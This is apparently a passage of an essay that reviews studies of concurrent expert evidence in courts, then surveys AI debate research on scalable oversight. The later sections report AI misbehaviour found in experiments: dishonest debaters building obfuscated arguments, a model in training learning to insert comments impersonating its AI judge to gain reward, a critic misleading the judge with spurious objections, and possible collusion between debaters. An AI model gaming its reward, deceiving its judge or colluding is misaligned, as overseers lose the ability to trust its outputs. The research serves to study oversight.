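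Accuracy is a separate matter, and Butt's main example of it comes from the Kilmore East litigation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, had attributed the power line's failure to a jammed connection. The experts in the litigation concluded instead that the cause was a lightning strike before Black Saturday, and the commission's own expert had to revise his opinion. Butt presents this as proof that concurrent evidence corrected a mistake.

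The experts may well have been right, but the case settled, so no court ruled on the cause. It is also unclear how much joint questioning contributed to the discovery. The newspaper article that Butt cites for it appeared in March 2013, almost a year before the joint session whose transcript he reproduces. At least some of the credit may belong to the experts' earlier investigations, which they could also have carried out for a traditional trial.

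A judge should give experts' agreement less weight if they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose two experts each answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. So when they agree, they will be right in 81 cases out of 82, or about 99% of the time. But if they learned the same faulty method and always make the same mistakes, they will always agree and still be right only 90% of the time, so the second expert makes the judge more confident without making the answer more likely to be right.

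Real experts fall somewhere between these extremes, and a judge has little means of telling where. Joint questioning cannot expose an error that all the experts share, however willing they are to criticise each other. Somebody from outside the field is more likely to expose it, as is a test that could prove both experts wrong. Edmond sees one advantage in the old procedure, which is that open conflict between the parties' experts constantly reminds the court that expertise has limits. A judge who has watched two opponents reach agreement is less likely to ask for another test.

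## What studies show about time, cost, narrowing and quality

Researchers have mostly studied concurrent evidence by asking participants what they thought of it. Judges, lawyers and experts generally say that it helps, although fewer than half of each group in an English survey thought it saved the parties money. These opinions are useful, but a judge can find a hearing very helpful and still reach the wrong conclusion, which the surveys could not detect.

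### Who took part in the studies

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal ran what seems to have been the first study. *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal* (Downes, 2004) describes its design and interim results. The tribunal wanted at least 50 cases, all from New South Wales and all with lawyers on both sides. Its members, who decide the cases, filled in a questionnaire after each one, and the tribunal also asked the lawyers and experts for their views. By the end of January 2004, about 30 hearings had used the procedure, and 22 of those cases were finished. As far as Downes knew, every expert so far had been a medical specialist. About 60% of the cases chosen were compensation claims, and the rest concerned veterans.

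The Administrative Appeals Tribunal published its full evaluation in 2005. The evaluation covered nearly 50 cases and showed that concurrent evidence was "generally effective and broadly liked, even by lawyers", according to a speech to barristers that deliberately left out the statistics (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2006). The interim figures are more informative, though they come from only 26 questionnaires.

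Tribunal members chose which cases to hear jointly, using much the same criteria that the Administrative Review Tribunal uses now. They rejected 45 cases that met the basic conditions. Downes had reasons for 32 of these. In ten, members thought the experts' levels of expertise were too different, in six that joint evidence would cost too much, and in five that it would lengthen the hearing. This selection was sensible, but it removed many of the cases in which the procedure would probably have done badly. The results therefore show how joint evidence performed in cases where members already expected it to work.

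The largest set of published figures comes from the Civil Justice Council, which surveyed judges, lawyers and experts in 2016. It sent questionnaires to about 50 judges and received 14 usable replies. It reached lawyers and experts through blogs, conferences and professional bodies, so their response rate is unknown, but 33 lawyers and 51 experts replied. The table shows how many respondents thought joint questioning had done better than other ways of hearing experts.

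| Aim | Judges (6 answered) | Lawyers (32 answered) | Experts (51 answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving hearing time | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Improving the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 59% |
| Helping the court decide disputed issues | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| Saving the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

Only six judges answered these questions, so 83% means five judges and 33% means two. If 70% of all judges held some opinion, six judges picked at random would all hold it about 12% of the time. The judges' column also leaves out those most likely to be sceptical. Seven of the 14 judges had never ordered a joint session, and the survey did not ask them to rate one. Three of those seven had been involved in cases where somebody suggested one, and all three said that traditional methods seemed good enough.

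The lawyers' answers are weak evidence about English courts, because only four of the lawyers had seen the procedure there. Most had seen it in arbitration (21) or in foreign courts (9). The experts had more relevant experience, since 22 had testified jointly in England or Wales. The council found no clear difference between people who knew the procedure from different places, but it could easily have missed one because so few lawyers had seen it in English courts.

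Edmond instead interviewed people in New South Wales, including judges, court staff, lawyers and experts. He did not count answers, so his work cannot show what proportion of lawyers held a view, but interviewees could describe problems that a questionnaire would not have covered. He found that lawyers on average disliked the procedure, though those who knew it best were not always the harshest critics. Solicitors, who prepare cases, mostly complained about the private conferences, while barristers objected to the changes at trial. Experts generally favoured joint testimony but were a little less sure about the conferences.

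The Manchester pilot ran for two years from June 2010. Hazel Genn of University College London wrote about it in an interim report and a 2013 article. The Civil Justice Council called the study limited and gave that as one reason for doing another. The pilot required consent, which would have tended to exclude anyone who expected to be worse off with concurrent evidence. Waksman, the lead judge, also advocated the procedure.

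*Conferral of experts and concurrent evidence what do experts think*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, describes interviews that Western Australia's State Administrative Tribunal held with experts who had testified there over ten years. The questions covered time and cost, how well the process identified the real issues, the expert's role and the quality of the questions put to experts. One very experienced expert reported seeing many days saved in building disputes because the tribunal concentrated on the right issues. De Villiers also draws on the tribunal's research in an article on Australian court reform. Experts who appear regularly before a tribunal have a reason not to criticise it when it asks for their opinion, though several did suggest improvements.

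KordaMentha (2021), a firm whose forensic accountants work as expert witnesses, carried out the most recent of these surveys with the Australian Bar Association. Over 85% of participants agreed that concurrent evidence was useful, and 90% of the judges preferred it to traditional cross-examination. The firm's announcement doesn't give the number of judges, so the 90% could be a small group. Participants were also volunteers. The NSW Bar Association's *ABA KordaMentha Concurrent Evidence Practices Survey* (2021) invited anyone with first-hand experience to take part. Most participants were senior, but more than 60% had been involved in fewer than ten instances of concurrent evidence.

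### Hearing time

Judges have often estimated how much time a joint session saved. The first three examples below come from the Civil Justice Council and the last two from Edmond.

| Case | Time taken | Judge's or tribunal's estimate for a traditional hearing |
|---|---|---|
| *Re Baby X* | 4 hours | 2 days |
| *Streetmap v Google* | 1 day | 2 days |
| *Fluor v ZPMC* | 3 days | 5 days |
| *Ironbridge Holdings* | Less than a day | A week or more |
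| *Uniting Church Homes* | 1 day (whole final hearing) | Up to 2 weeks |

McClellan went further and said evidence that might have needed several days could take half the time, or as little as 20% of it. These figures are guesses. An experienced judge can make a good guess, but nobody can hear the same witnesses again in the traditional way to compare the times.

*Fluor* shows how far off such a guess might be. Before the trial, Edwards-Stuart had ordered a timetable that allowed 22.5 hours for the three pairs of experts. Each pair finished in four or five hours, for a total of 12 to 15, so the procedure he used took at least a third less time than he had allowed for it. He may have meant the timetable as an upper limit, but a timetable for a traditional hearing would also have included some slack. If a traditional hearing had finished early by the same proportion, most or all of the two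 days he believed he had saved would disappear.

Some of the savings also have other explanations. In *Stratton v Patel*, a dispute about defects in a London restaurant, the judge limited most of the expert evidence to a single day of joint questioning because both sides' bills were rising so fast. The limit itself saved time, and a judge can limit cross-examination too. In *Uniting Church Homes*, the tribunal credited its management of the case as well as the joint session. Experts who have already settled half their disputes in a private conference will need less time in court however they testify.

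Tribunal members who completed a questionnaire after every case reported more modest time savings than judges who wrote about memorable cases. Downes reported 26 responses. In 17 of them, members said the hearing took as long as it otherwise would have, while eight reported a shorter hearing and one a longer one. When asked about the expert evidence alone, members reported no difference in 14 responses, a saving in ten and an increase in two. The savings ranged from an hour or less to two hours. In one of the slower cases, the lawyers seem to have taken the doctors through a traditional examination after the doctors had covered much of the material together.

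These members were also comparing a real hearing with an imaginary one, and they had avoided cases they expected to run longer. But their answers have an advantage over the published judgments because they include unremarkable hearings. A judge whose joint session saved no time has little reason to mention it.

The size of the case may explain much of the difference. When two doctors disagree about a bad back, their evidence is short, so there is little time to save. With ten experts, lawyers in a traditional trial have to introduce the same issue ten times. In a joint session, as Edmond points out, most of the experts can simply endorse or qualify what a colleague has said. In a 2005 Administrative Appeals Tribunal hearing about importing elephants for two Australian zoos, sixteen experts finished in four days, with up to four testifying at once. That was quick by ordinary standards, even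 without an estimate of how long separate testimony would have taken.

Whether joint questioning saves time also depends on what the lawyers do afterwards. In the English survey, 13 of the 32 lawyers thought it had saved no hearing time and one could not tell. Five of these 14 had been in cases where the experts also went through a full cross-examination. Adding a joint session to a traditional hearing is unlikely to shorten it, though the session may be worth the extra time for other reasons.

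### Total cost

Most people who believed that joint sessions saved time did not say that the sessions also saved money, even though a shorter hearing is cheaper to attend. Of the lawyers who answered the Civil Justice Council, 28% saw a saving for the parties, 53% saw none and 19% could not say. Experts were more optimistic, with 45% seeing a saving and 35% seeing none, but they may know less about the lawyers' bills. The council found the result counter-intuitive and wanted it investigated.

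The most likely explanation is that much of the expense moves to an earlier stage. The parties pay for the experts' conference and the drafting of the joint report, and often for negotiations over the agenda. Their lawyers still do almost as much preparation, and the public pays for the judge's extra reading. The council acknowledged that this reading might sometimes outweigh the time saved at trial.

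A joint session can also use more of the experts' time while using less of the court's. Suppose two experts would each testify for three hours in a traditional trial but can finish together in four. The hearing falls from six hours to four, but the parties pay for eight hours of experts' time instead of six. If each expert would have sat through the other's testimony anyway to advise the lawyers, the parties would have paid for twelve hours, so the joint session saves them four hours of fees.

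One of the experts Edmond interviewed said that the court's costs might have fallen but that clients' costs had risen by 150%. This was one person's estimate, and it seems to cover all the reforms, including the conferences. It still shows a weakness in the judges' accounts, since judges see how long a hearing lasts but not what the parties spent before it. The English survey has a similar weakness because it collected impressions of cost rather than bills. Downes's tribunal planned to study cost, but his interim results covered only time.

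### Narrowing and settlement

The narrowing of disputed issues should be easier to measure than most of the claimed benefits, because a researcher could list the issues in dispute in the experts' original reports, in the joint report and after the hearing. The surveys relied on recollection instead. One judge told the Civil Justice Council that experts who knew a joint session was coming were more likely to agree or narrow their differences, but the experts Edmond interviewed doubted that they could substantially reduce disagreement, in the courtroom or outside it.

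Two comments in the English survey suggest that joint sessions may end in more agreement partly because the experts were already close to it. One expert thought that joint questioning in construction cases needed experts who had already made significant progress in narrowing their disagreement. Another thought it worked best when the experts had already met and written a clear statement. If judges choose joint sessions for experts who are already making progress, those sessions will end in more agreement even if questioning the experts together has no effect.

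Agreement between experts can also be a misleading measure of progress. A lawyer in the same survey said that joint sessions tended to produce a middle ground, with neither expert prevailing. Such a compromise would add to the number of agreed issues even if one expert had been right.

The effect on settlement is even harder to interpret. At least 37 of the cases that tribunal members chose for joint evidence ended without it, mostly because the parties settled. Downes quotes one member who was "convinced" that the prospect of concurrent evidence had helped produce a settlement. This is plausible, because a party with a weak expert may not want that expert to sit next to a strong one. But many cases settle shortly before a hearing whatever the procedure, and Downes gives no settlement rate for similar cases under the traditional procedure. Most of the English lawyers who answered said that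 joint questioning had not led to an earlier settlement or that the question did not apply, and none said that it had.

### Neutrality

Judges and experts disagree most about whether joint testimony makes experts less partisan. Twenty-one of Downes's 26 respondents said it had made the evidence more objective. Of the 50 experts who answered the question in the English survey, 22 thought their colleagues testified more neutrally in a joint session, 21 thought they did not, and 7 could not say.

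The tribunal members' answers are weaker evidence than they seem. One of their main reasons for choosing a case was that they expected concurrent evidence to improve objectivity, so many were reporting that their own prediction had come true. They may also have judged objectivity by the experts' manner. Two doctors who discuss a patient courteously seem more objective than two under hostile questioning, even if neither has changed the opinion their client paid for. The experts know more about how much the format affects them, though they may not want to admit that they were ever partisan.

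An expert told Edmond about feeling "a little bit more heat" when the paying client was present, and the client is still in the room during a joint session. Several comments in the English survey describe joint sessions as either reducing or increasing partisanship. One expert found colleagues more reasonable when they had to face each other, while a lawyer thought the relaxed setting made it easier for an expert to slip into arguing the client's case.

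A joint session might also help the judge to recognise partisan experts, even if it does not make them less partisan. An expert who had testified in Singapore said that side-by-side questioning had let the judge pick out the experts who acted as advocates. But a lawyer said that judges found it harder to detect "schooled up" witnesses than in ordinary cross-examination. The Civil Justice Council did not ask all its respondents about this, so there is no way to tell which experience is more common.

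### Comprehension

The strongest support is for the claim that joint testimony makes expert evidence easier to follow. In all 26 responses, tribunal members said that the experts had been able to comment on the facts as they emerged at the hearing, when they might otherwise have relied on notes made in a consulting room months before. In 24 responses, members said that it was easier to compare the experts and that the procedure had improved their decision-making. In 17, they found the decision easier to write, and in 11 they found it quicker. In England, 62% of experts thought that their evidence was easier for the court to understand, and 58% thought that they could express their views better.

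Even Edmond accepts that the procedure can have this benefit, and it would be surprising if hearing both experts' answers together did not help.

The surveys asked judges for their impressions of the evidence and asked experts to guess what the judge had taken in. But people often misjudge how well they have understood something, and a clear explanation of a bad argument can leave a listener more confident but no better informed. A simple test of understanding would have been for the judge to write down each expert's reasoning after the session and for the experts to mark it. This could also have checked one English expert's worry that a judge who does not yet understand the science may never ask the question that would clarify it.

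The survey's answers on quality are harder to interpret because it did not define the term. Five of the six English judges and 27 of the 32 lawyers said that joint questioning had improved the quality of the evidence, but only 30 of the 51 experts agreed. A judge could have meant that the evidence was clearer, a lawyer that it was less guarded, and an expert that it was scientifically better. The experts, who are best placed to judge scientific quality, were the least likely to report an improvement.

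### Whether experts tested each other

In the Civil Justice Council's survey, only 15 of 49 experts said that the judge had invited them to question the other expert directly, while 18 of 32 lawyers said that their expert had been able to question the other. The two groups were mostly describing different cases, and many of the lawyers were describing arbitrations. Direct questioning between experts is what most clearly distinguishes concurrent evidence from answering the judge in turn, yet more than two-thirds of the experts had apparently testified together without being invited to do it.

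The experts' opportunities were not always equal either. About 39% of experts and 44% of lawyers said the judge had not put the same questions to both sides. This is sometimes reasonable, because a question may concern only one expert's field. The order in which experts answer also matters, because the second can respond to the first. Three-quarters of the lawyers said the judge had alternated the order, but 61% of the experts said the judge had not.

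One medical expert described a case in which the claimant had called one expert and the defendants had called two in the same field. The claimant's expert sat first in the row and gave evidence first, so the other two could criticise that evidence, but the claimant's expert had no turn to reply. Eventually the expert interrupted and got the judge's permission to respond. A more timid witness might have let the criticisms stand, and the judge could have taken that silence for agreement.

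Experts also had little time to prepare for joint testimony. Eighteen of the 51 learned on the day of the trial or hearing that they would testify jointly, and one reported five minutes' warning. Another 20 found out only after the last pre-trial hearing or in the final weeks. Yet 39 of the 48 who answered said that knowing about the joint session had not changed how they prepared. This may be more worrying than the short notice, because some of the few who did prepare differently wrote questions for the opposing expert, which would make a joint session better at finding mistakes.

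Some of this may have improved since 2016, but the Australian survey suggests that the concerns persisted there. Half the judges told KordaMentha that there had been "much improvement" in concurrent evidence over the previous five years, compared with 8% of experts. Judges who have adjusted the procedure to suit themselves would naturally notice the improvement more than witnesses who have to adapt to each judge. Participants often complained that practice was inconsistent and wanted common guidelines for the higher courts. *Concurrent Evidence Survey Experts perspective* (Stone, Davitt and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier notice for experts among the main themes.

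### Detection of error

In the English survey, the question closest to missed errors was whether lawyers thought the court had suffered an "information deficit" compared with a traditional hearing. Nine simply said no and one said yes. Others thought it depended on how well the judge had prepared, or that a tribunal's questions were usually less rigorous than a lawyer's. Eleven lawyers said they had not felt inhibited from challenging the experts, and two said they had. One described a judge who refused to allow cross-examination on points the experts seemed to have agreed in their joint report.

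These answers are reassuring only about errors that the lawyers knew of, because someone who never noticed a mistake will not report that the hearing failed to expose it. One expert wrote that the arbitrator could have missed something by relying on her own questions, "but in this case she did not". The expert may have been right, but would have written the same if everyone in the room had missed an error.

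A court's decision about which valuer or doctor to believe is usually final, so researchers have no known right answer to check it against. Appeals are a poor substitute, since an appeal court normally looks for errors of law and leaves most findings of fact alone. Researchers use satisfaction surveys instead because they are cheap, but a judge can be very satisfied with a persuasive expert who was wrong.

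The studies also lacked a proper comparison group. Downes's tribunal was well placed to create one by randomly assigning suitable cases to concurrent or ordinary expert evidence, then comparing hearing lengths, the parties' costs and settlement rates. The 45 cases that members rejected as unsuitable could not serve as a comparison group, because members rejected many of them for reasons that would have affected the results. Random assignment would have answered the questions about time and cost fairly well, though not the question about accuracy.

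To test accuracy, researchers need a simulated dispute in which they have planted the mistakes themselves. The Manchester pilot came close to the right format. Waksman took a training demonstration to Manchester, London and Birmingham to show other judges how the procedure worked. Two forensic accountants went through a traditional cross-examination and then covered the same ground in a joint session. The audience always saw the joint session second, so anyone who understood it better might have done so only because they were hearing the dispute again.

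In an experiment, researchers could show each version to a different group of judges, with a flaw such as a double-counted risk hidden in one accountant's figures. They could then count how many judges in each group found it. They would also need to include some unusual but sound calculations and count how often judges wrongly rejected them, because a procedure that made judges suspicious of everything would catch every planted error. The accountants would need a reason to defend a bad figure, perhaps a bonus for persuading the judge, since volunteers with nothing at stake might concede a mistake much more readily than experts testifying for a client.

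## Cross-examination between AI debaters

AI researchers have run the kind of experiments that the courts lack. In AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers can choose questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right.

The method is meant for work that a supervisor cannot check directly. Developers train AI models partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the rater cannot, training also rewards answers that merely look right, and the model learns to produce them.

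### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving an AI model an opponent. Both debaters see a question, answer it and then exchange arguments. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Debate is mainly a training method, and the developer can later use the model's answers without running a debate.

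The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, so training will favour honest answers. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy, both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

A weak judge can decide the winner because the debate narrows the dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation, and the reviewer objects to one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the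 program uses a different version of the library. The judge can check the version without reading the rest of the program.

### Questions for an earlier copy

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of the idea with people in every role. The questions were tricky physics problems, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. The experimenters chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong.

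In free discussion, the dishonest debater was often evasive. They could pretend not to understand a precise question or reply with one of their own. The experimenters therefore had each debater list the claims that supported their answer. The other debater could object, and the next round dealt with only one of the objections. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but they could still shift the meanings of their words.

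The experimenters illustrated this problem with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first claim, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Each claim is true on one reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice. Since the next round deals with only one claim, the debater never has to defend both readings together.

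The remedy is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of which claim the opponent went on to challenge, whereas a witness in court cannot forget what has happened since testifying. In the example, the opponent asks the copy which of the two ranges includes 5.

- If only the lower range does, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left in the upper range.
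- If only the upper range does, the first claim is false, because the lower range contains only 2 and 3.
- If both do, the two claims are true but do not add up to five primes.

The opponent can then attack the part of the argument that is false given the copy's answer. If the debater later gives a different answer, the opponent can quote the copy to show the judge the contradiction. Asking the current debater would work less well, because it would know which claim was under attack and could choose a definition that made that claim true.

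The experimenters could not copy people, so they devised substitutes. Debaters could go back to where an ambiguous term first appeared and replay the debate from there, or a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer the question.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination can make a debater commit to a claim, but the opponent still has to know which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often avoid defeat with an obfuscated argument, which has many steps and an error that neither debater can locate.

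Suppose an argument has 200 steps, all of which must hold, and an expert is 99.5% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all hold is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The expert should therefore think the argument is probably wrong and expect it to contain one bad step on average. But the expert can't tell the judge which step is bad, because every step looks almost certainly sound. If exactly one is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is only 5%.

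An expert can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the error in the argument for it. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains no factor. At least one of the claims about the ranges must be false, but finding it means finding a factor, which may be impractical for both debaters.

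A dishonest debater can also construct such arguments by a general method. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. The debater can split each assertion in a similar way, and after eight rounds there are 256 claims, of which exactly one is false. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

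The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because an honest one may also need hundreds of steps. An honest opponent would say that an obfuscated argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same of a sound argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be right in the sound argument and almost certainly in the obfuscated one too.

The original theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, without that assumption, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a debater to find a single error or robust enough to survive a few errors.

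### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. In their protocol, a prover answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims. An estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to refute any of them. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover breaks that subclaim down further, and this continues until the last round reaches something that a human can judge. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

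Suppose both debaters know that exactly one step in a 200-step argument is false, but neither knows which. The estimator can treat every step as equally likely to be the false one, and so reject the conclusion while giving each step a 99.5% probability of being true. The prover will probably pick a true step, where the estimator is off by only half a percentage point. The prover then gains very little, even though nobody has found the flaw.

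However, an estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument. To rule this out, the protocol needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the probability that each subclaim's answer is wrong is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion is wrong is then at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

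For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of those favourable studies, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to hold, a single error can overturn it, so ρ is 10.

The main theorem has two parts. First, if an honest prover has a stable argument of depth d and the right answer to every subclaim, its expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover there is an estimator that limits its average reward to the same amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin, η. A prover can therefore get the full reward only by answering nearly every question correctly. The second part holds even if the argument is unstable, so instability does not help a dishonest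 prover, though it may make an honest one lose the debate.

Stability affects how much computation the protocol needs. At a depth of three, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The margin η must be small compared with the reward, and the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², so the less stable argument requires about 1,500 times as much computation if the two are otherwise the same size. The protocol suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence much better than those that rest on long chains of deduction.

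The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The theorem assumes that the human's judgement in the last round is right. It establishes that a good enough estimator exists, but doesn't show that training will produce one.

Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, tested this by training language models to play the game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still classed the result as a failure of incentives. This suggests that the equilibrium may be difficult to reach, though one failed implementation does not refute a theorem about it.

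### Early experiments with debate and consultancy

Most debate experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI or human consultant who may argue for a wrong answer. Researchers originally assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Critics objected that this made consultancy look worse than it was, because it forced consultants to defend answers they would not have given. In a later version, called open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer.

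The early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed longer exchanges. Human debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see, and the judge could respond between turns. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many of the errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

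Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in 2024, again with a hidden passage. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. An opponent therefore seems to matter more as advisers become more persuasive.

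*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect in preliminary tests with one AI model, and notes that Khan's results were similar. A judge who cannot see where an argument is weak may not know what to ask.

In these experiments, a debater could win by finding the right quotation, which is easier than explaining a flaw in an argument that the judge has already read. Also in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

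### When a critic helps

Several later studies examined when debate works. In 2025 Engels and colleagues compared four ways for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the gap grew. In another 2025 study, judges tended to favour whichever debater spoke second, so some experimenters now have both debaters write at the same time.

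Elasky and colleagues gave weaker AI judges 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much debate raised the judge's score compared with open consultancy. The score gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

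| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. Running two consultants instead of one did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain did not come only from more computing power.

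Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct solution and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate failed when the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the criticism rather than checking it. For instance, when the smaller gpt-oss model judged correctly, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of the consultancies that the researchers reviewed, but in only 16–31% of the debates.

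This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings, so other explanations can fit too. The team's later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and says that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of ability, whereas the paper had found that the judge's raw ability did not predict the result.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairings the judge reached the same verdict without them 94–99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a single decision about a checkable answer.

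### Human and AI judges

The largest recent study with people found a clearer benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

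Debate seems to have improved accuracy, which rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. However, the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean. In another condition, participants who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than chance.

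Combining several judges' answers improved accuracy. In a vote weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. More confident judges were also more reliable, and those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no beliefs in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that change was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Models that already answer most questions correctly have little to gain from a debate, and it can still lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones. That would help explain Claude's result, but not why GPT-5.2 improved from almost the same starting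 point.

### Training with debate

These results all concern a judge's verdict on a finished debate, but the original proposal was to use debate for training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report the first experiment in which training the debaters made judges more accurate. Their models practised against copies of themselves on reading-comprehension questions and had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

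*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model trained with rewards from an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure what the model had learned.

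In the ordinary version of this training, the model wrote solutions and the judge rewarded those that seemed right. The rewards kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy reached a higher peak and then held steady.

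| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small. The steadiness probably matters more, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

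The critic was much less impressive. It found real gaps in the solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to sway the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote at such length that it won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, which may have kept it from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

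In a companion article, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They want it to attack the model's first answer like a "highly motivated defense attorney", because the developer keeps only that answer from the debate. This is reasonable if false criticism merely makes the model write clearer solutions, but riskier if the judge believes the criticism and penalises correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate fails if the two AIs collude, which they might do if they were already misaligned before training began.

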